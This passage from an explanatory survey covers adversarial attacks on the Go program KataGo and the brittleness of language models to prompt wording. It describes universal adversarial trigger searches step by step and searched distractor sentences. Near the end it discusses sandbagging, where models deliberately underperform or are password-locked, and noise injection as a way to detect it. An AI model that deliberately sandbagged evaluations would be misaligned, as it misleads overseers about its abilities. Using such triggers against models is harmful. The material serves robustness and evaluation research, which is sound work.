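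They then tested whether the loop was responsible. They took positions with a circular group and broke the loop by changing the colour of one stone. This did not change the best move or the safety of any group, and it shifted the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. The comparison showed that the closed loop was a spurious feature, which the opponent's wins alone could not have established.

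The network's activations for the two positions differed most clearly in a few channels of the twenty-sixth layer. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the loop without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This explanation fits the errors, but the measurements do not prove it.

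People can use the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the trained opponent's games and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Without any further training, the trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

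Such positions are rare in ordinary games, so we can learn little from them about how often KataGo errs in normal use. Many people had played KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

### Whether retraining fixed the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions with circular groups. By May 2023 the original opponent lost all 400 test games against a new version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new versions, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It still won with circular groups, but they were built in a slightly different way.

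In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much of the special training. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new opponents against each defended program, and every opponent in the table won with circular groups.

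| Program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search still helped KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the win rate against the December 2023 program fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search rose to 65,536 visits. The defences also increased the computing needed for an attack, but the opponent in the third row needed only 26% as much as the program it attacked. Another new opponent used less than 5% and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.

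Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to loops. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. An opponent that used this trick won 91% of its games against the December 2023 program at 512 visits.

The nine rounds of training did make KataGo resistant to the opponents it had already faced. To a person, the new attacks differed only subtly from the old ones and were no harder to defend against. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that circular groups vary enormously in their size, their liberties and the groups inside them. Self-play explores ordinary fights well but rarely produces loops, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not seem to carry over to them. A trained opponent finds only one or two of the resulting flaws, so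 fixing those leaves many others.

In 2026 KataGo itself adopted transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights but gives no results for circular groups. The 78% in the table suggests that changing only the network would not remove the weakness.

KataGo remains far ahead of people in ordinary play. The Korean player Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, faced it in July 2026 with a head start of two stones in the second game (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game badly but won the match two games to one (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

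A month later Ke Jie, who once played against the program AlphaGo, said in a live stream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing messy, deliberately foolish moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark matches what the expert on Wang's team had done several years earlier, though it is not a controlled test.

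## Language models: varied wording and searched wording

A language model accepts any text, whereas a Go opponent can only place stones or pass. People can put the same question to a model in countless ways, so testers can vary the wording at random and measure how much accuracy changes, or search for wording that makes the model fail. Nasr and colleagues used such searches to break defences for language models. On ordinary tasks with known answers, accuracy swings widely under random variation alone, although some of the swings come from how testers mark the answers.

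### Random prompt formats

A language model's prompt, the text it receives, often includes a few solved examples. These can be laid out in different ways, for instance with "Passage:" or "PASSAGE -". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such choices in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that generates plausible formats by varying capitalization, separators, spacing and option numbering without changing the words.

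One study tested ten randomly chosen prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the examples fixed. The best format beat the worst by a median of 7.5 percentage points. In one task, where the model had to name the type of stereotype in a short passage, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four possible labels would average 25%, so the colons probably pushed the model toward a label that was rarely correct.

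With 320 formats per task, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and 6.4 points for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Testing only ten formats often understated the spread, and drawing ten more widened it by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.

Sclar and colleagues drew all the formats at random, but used the model's results to decide which ones to test on more questions. With 51,200 model runs, this method estimated the spread to within one point of its true value, compared with four points when they divided the runs equally.

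A search that adjusted the formats themselves would probably have gained little. To check, the researchers changed one element of a format, then another, and recorded whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. This happened in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Square Attack succeeds on images because many small changes add up, but the success of one change to a format is almost no help in predicting the effect of the next. Sampling error may explain part of this result, since each accuracy was measured on only 250 questions and many formats differed little in accuracy.

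### The worst of several paraphrases

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected any that had changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. A version of GPT-4 then compared each model's response with its own and estimated the chance that the model's was better. The table gives this win rate for the worst and best of the eleven wordings (the original and its paraphrases), chosen separately for each request, and the average over all eleven.

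| Model | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5.4% | 19.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |

Some of this gap would appear even if wording had no effect, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is always below their average. Testing a model eleven times with the same wording would show how much of the gap is noise.

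The worst wording also differed between models. Even the three Llama models had only 2% of their worst wordings in common, and all seven models had almost none in common. A tester therefore cannot reuse a standard list of bad paraphrases across models.

### How much of the spread comes from marking

Sclar and colleagues scored answers automatically, by checking either which option the model gave the highest probability or whether its output began with the expected text. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can fail both tests. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of scoring with using a second language model to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

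Google's Gemma-2 had an accuracy of 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions across twelve prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options. When a second model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Rankings of four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) likewise found, in 140,000 outputs from four models, that much of the effect of format on accuracy depends on whether a program can extract the answer.

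But a steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models ran without randomness, so the templates must have caused nearly all of these changes, apart from any marking mistakes. An engineer can therefore largely ignore the template when only the average accuracy matters, but not when the same question needs to get the same answer every time.

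### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the questions in four ways: word-level damage such as typos and extra spaces, padding with symbols or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

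| Model | Word damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and spacing errors still lowered the scores of the commercial models about as much as those of the open ones. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of word damage only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so their figures include some run-to-run variation. They also required the models to answer with a single letter, which may have caused some of the losses.

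A prompt format can be harmless for most models and damaging for one. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the rate at which Gemini Flash followed instructions was 11 to 18 points lower when a long list of them came as prose or a table instead of plain text. The other models' rates changed by no more than about 2.5 points. Gemini often returned a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking instead of the requested essay.

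*AcuityBench* (2026) tested how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 85.3% of them in a question-and-answer format and 72.7% in conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 77.2% in both, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.8% in the question-and-answer format and 78.0% in conversation. The ranking of the three models in conversation was therefore the reverse of their ranking in the question-and-answer format.

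### Why searching text is harder than searching pixels

PGD can brighten a pixel slightly, but a language model's input can only change by whole tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A search can calculate how a slight change in those numbers would affect the loss, but it then has to pick another real token, whose embedding may be far from the original.

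The gradient can be misleading over the distance between two words. Suppose a single number e represents each word, and the score for a wrong answer is e − e²/2. At the current word, e is 0 and the slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that a word at 3 would raise the score by 3 and a word at 1 would raise it by 1. The word at 3 actually lowers the score by 1.5, while the word at 1 raises it by 0.5. Text searches therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist and then run the model on each candidate.

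The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tokens added. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester can try adding each one, but there are about 10¹⁴ ways to add three.

Changing words can also change the correct answer. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that some paraphrases written by a language model added or left out information, despite automatic cleaning. A fall in accuracy then reflects errors by both the paraphrasing model and the answering model. Text has no equivalent of the small limit on pixel changes that nearly guarantees an image's correct answer stays the same, so people or another model must check the altered questions.

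### Trigger words and shortcuts in the training data

A search for one addition that works on many inputs can reveal a feature the model relies on everywhere. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for such additions, called triggers:

1. Put a neutral word, such as "the", in front of every input in a batch.
2. Choose a wrong answer, and compute the gradient of the loss for that answer, averaged over the batch.
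3. For each word in the vocabulary, estimate the change in loss as (e′ − e) · ∇L, where e is the current word's embedding and e′ the new one's.
4. Run the model with the most promising words and keep the best.
5. Repeat with new batches, changing each word in turn if the trigger has several.

They tested models that classify pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows accuracy on entailment pairs after they added one word to the start of the second sentence. They did not use the held-out model in the search.

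| Added word | Model used in the search | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| nobody | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 0.50% | 0.71% |
| championship | 0.06% | 0.77% |

The word "nobody" could arguably make a true statement false, so some of the changed answers may not be errors. The word "championship" does not have this problem, and it lowered accuracy as much.

The trigger words match a known quirk of the training data. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences, and certain words were much more common under one label. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information,

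PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is zero when a word and a label are unrelated and rises as they occur together more often than chance would produce. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. Choosing words by this measure, without any search, worked almost as well: adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut the first model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.5% and 3.8%. Knowing the training data could thus replace the search on this task.

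Random wording was much less effective than searched wording in reading comprehension, where a model picks the answer to a question out of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues searched for words to put around "new york" so that the model would give it as the answer to any "where" question. The resulting phrase, or trigger, succeeded on 46.7% of these questions. They also built twenty random triggers for each type of question from words that often appear near its answers. The best of these was only slightly better than adding the target answer alone, which did much worse than a searched trigger. Shuffling the words of a searched trigger also usually made it much weaker, though some orders worked nearly as well.

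The search exposed a different shortcut here, in which the model matched the type of question to a plausible type of answer and largely ignored the rest of the question. When "where" questions were reduced to the word "where", the trigger succeeded every time.

### Removing words while the answer stays the same

A search can remove words as well as add them. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction. At each step, they used gradients to estimate which word mattered least and deleted it, continuing for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. People were less accurate on the shortened inputs than on the full ones, even though the models' answers had not changed.

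Random deletion would rarely remove as many words before the model's answer changed. Suppose a sentence has ten words and the model's answer depends on only one of them. Deleting words in random order leaves that word until last in one attempt out of ten on average, while a search that estimates each word's importance well does so every time.

The remaining words are enough to produce the answer, but the model did not necessarily use them in the full sentence. A one-word question is unlike almost anything in the training data, so the result has the same weakness as explanations built from unrealistic inputs. Feng and colleagues attribute the behaviour to overconfidence and sensitivity to small changes. They reduced it by training the models to be as uncertain as possible on the shortened inputs.

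### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that could be added to any mathematics problem to make models fail at it. DeepSeek R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, which would have slowed the search, so they used the cheaper DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o generated an addition and revised it in response to V3's answer, for up to 20 rounds.

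The search found changes that made V3 fail on 574 of the 1,618 problems it had solved. R1 also gave wrong answers to 114 of these altered problems. When Rajeev and colleagues checked them by hand, only 60% still had their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. They then picked three general additions and tested them on 225 new problems.

| Addition | Error rate of R1, relative to no addition | Error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs |
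|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The sentence about cats that gave the paper its name had no measurable effect on R1, although the abstract reports that it more than doubles the chance of an error. The largest effect on R1 came from a suggested answer, which is relevant to the problem. In one geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 identified contradictions in its reasoning and then answered 175.

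The combined figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three attempts give a model three chances to fail. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% without an addition to 4.5% when a failure with any of the three additions counted as an error. If the chance of an error in a single run is 1.5% and errors are independent, three runs without any addition would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives about 8.3%, compared with the 8.0% that Rajeev and colleagues measured. But errors tend to recur on the same problems, so three runs without additions would probably fail less often than this, and the additions may have a real effect. Rajeev and colleagues did not test randomly chosen sentences, which would have shown whether the sentences found by the search cause more errors than others.

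Even without a search, distracting text can lower accuracy far more when it resembles part of the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to mathematics problems, such as quantities belonging to other people or objects. Reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. With standard step-by-step prompting, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one benchmark.

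### Searching for harmful rewordings

A search can also produce natural-sounding rewordings. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write them by trial and error. The model earned a reward when a rewording kept the meaning of a factual question, differed from its other attempts and led a second small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer wrongly. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the meaning was kept and whether the answers were correct.

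They then tried the rewordings on other models, testing each model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. The table shows results on SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

The training never used GPT-5's responses, so a search aimed directly at GPT-5 might find more failures. As with rotated images, the failures are concentrated in some of the questions. GPT-5 failed at least once in five attempts on 26% of the questions, but if every question were equally likely to cause a failure, that figure would be 41%.

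These rates may overstate the effect of wording, because the test keeps only questions that the model got right the first time. Suppose a model gets a question right on 80% of attempts, whatever the wording. After one correct answer, five more attempts would include at least one error 67% of the time. The rates also leave out questions that a model gets wrong in the original wording but right when they are paraphrased. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many such cases. Comparing searched rewordings with repeats of the original question would separate errors caused by wording from errors caused by unstable knowledge.

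### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Plain random sampling usually misses very rare outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared two better ways to estimate these probabilities in small transformers.

One method is importance sampling, which they used much as Uesato and colleagues did for the humanoid. The tester searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The other method, extrapolation, needs no such input. The tester runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its internal values or output scores. The tester then fits a simple distribution to them and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. Suppose the target token's score is on average 10 below the highest score, with a standard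 deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, it closes about once in 3.5 million inputs. The tester can estimate this rate from a few thousand runs.

The table gives the average error over eight kinds of input for two of the models. Lower is better.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same estimate | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation from the gap between scores | 5.77 | 6.12 |
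| Extrapolation from internal values | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, each token chosen independently | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but neither of its two versions was best in every case. In the second model, the random walk had an error of 1.99 on the inputs labelled "hex", compared with 6.80 for choosing tokens independently. On those labelled "camel", the random walk had the larger error, 5.60 compared with 4.27.

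According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero, as with plain sampling. The method also requires the exact probability of every input, which nobody knows for real users' questions. Extrapolation from internal values tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Large values are more common than in the fitted distribution, and the method treats values as independent when they are not. These overestimates waste auditors' time, but the underestimates from importance sampling can hide a real danger.

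### Random noise in the weights

Random noise can also reveal an ability that a model does not show in ordinary tests. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), Tice and colleagues studied models that deliberately score below their true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Some were prompted to do badly, while others were password-locked, meaning they performed well only if the prompt contained a password.

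Tice and colleagues left the questions unchanged and added random noise to the model's weights. They raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, using only five noise vectors, and measured accuracy after each change. Noise normally makes a model worse, but the sandbagging models consistently improved at some noise levels.

With so many noise levels, even a model that isn't sandbagging will sometimes score a little higher by luck. Tice and colleagues therefore compared each improvement with the largest one that noise produced in the same model on the same benchmark without sandbagging. Among the sandbagging models, the improvement in a single random trial exceeded this maximum 61% of the time for Llama-8b and every time for a fine-tuned Mistral-7b. The password-locked models also improved with noise when the password was missing, but never when it was present.

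A likely explanation is that doing badly on purpose takes an extra step, since the model has to work out the right answer and then avoid it. Mild noise can disrupt that step before it destroys the underlying ability. Prompt search would be much harder on a password-locked model, because a nearly correct password may have no more effect than a completely wrong one. Adding noise to the weights avoids this problem because it does not require finding the password.

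A higher score under noise does not by itself prove that a model has a hidden ability. On a test with four options per question, a model that deliberately avoids the right answer might score 5%, and noise strong enough to make its answers random would raise that to 25%. A tester should therefore look for scores above the guessing rate. Tice and colleagues found that the right amount of noise was not consistent across models and benchmarks, so each new model needs its own sweep of noise levels.
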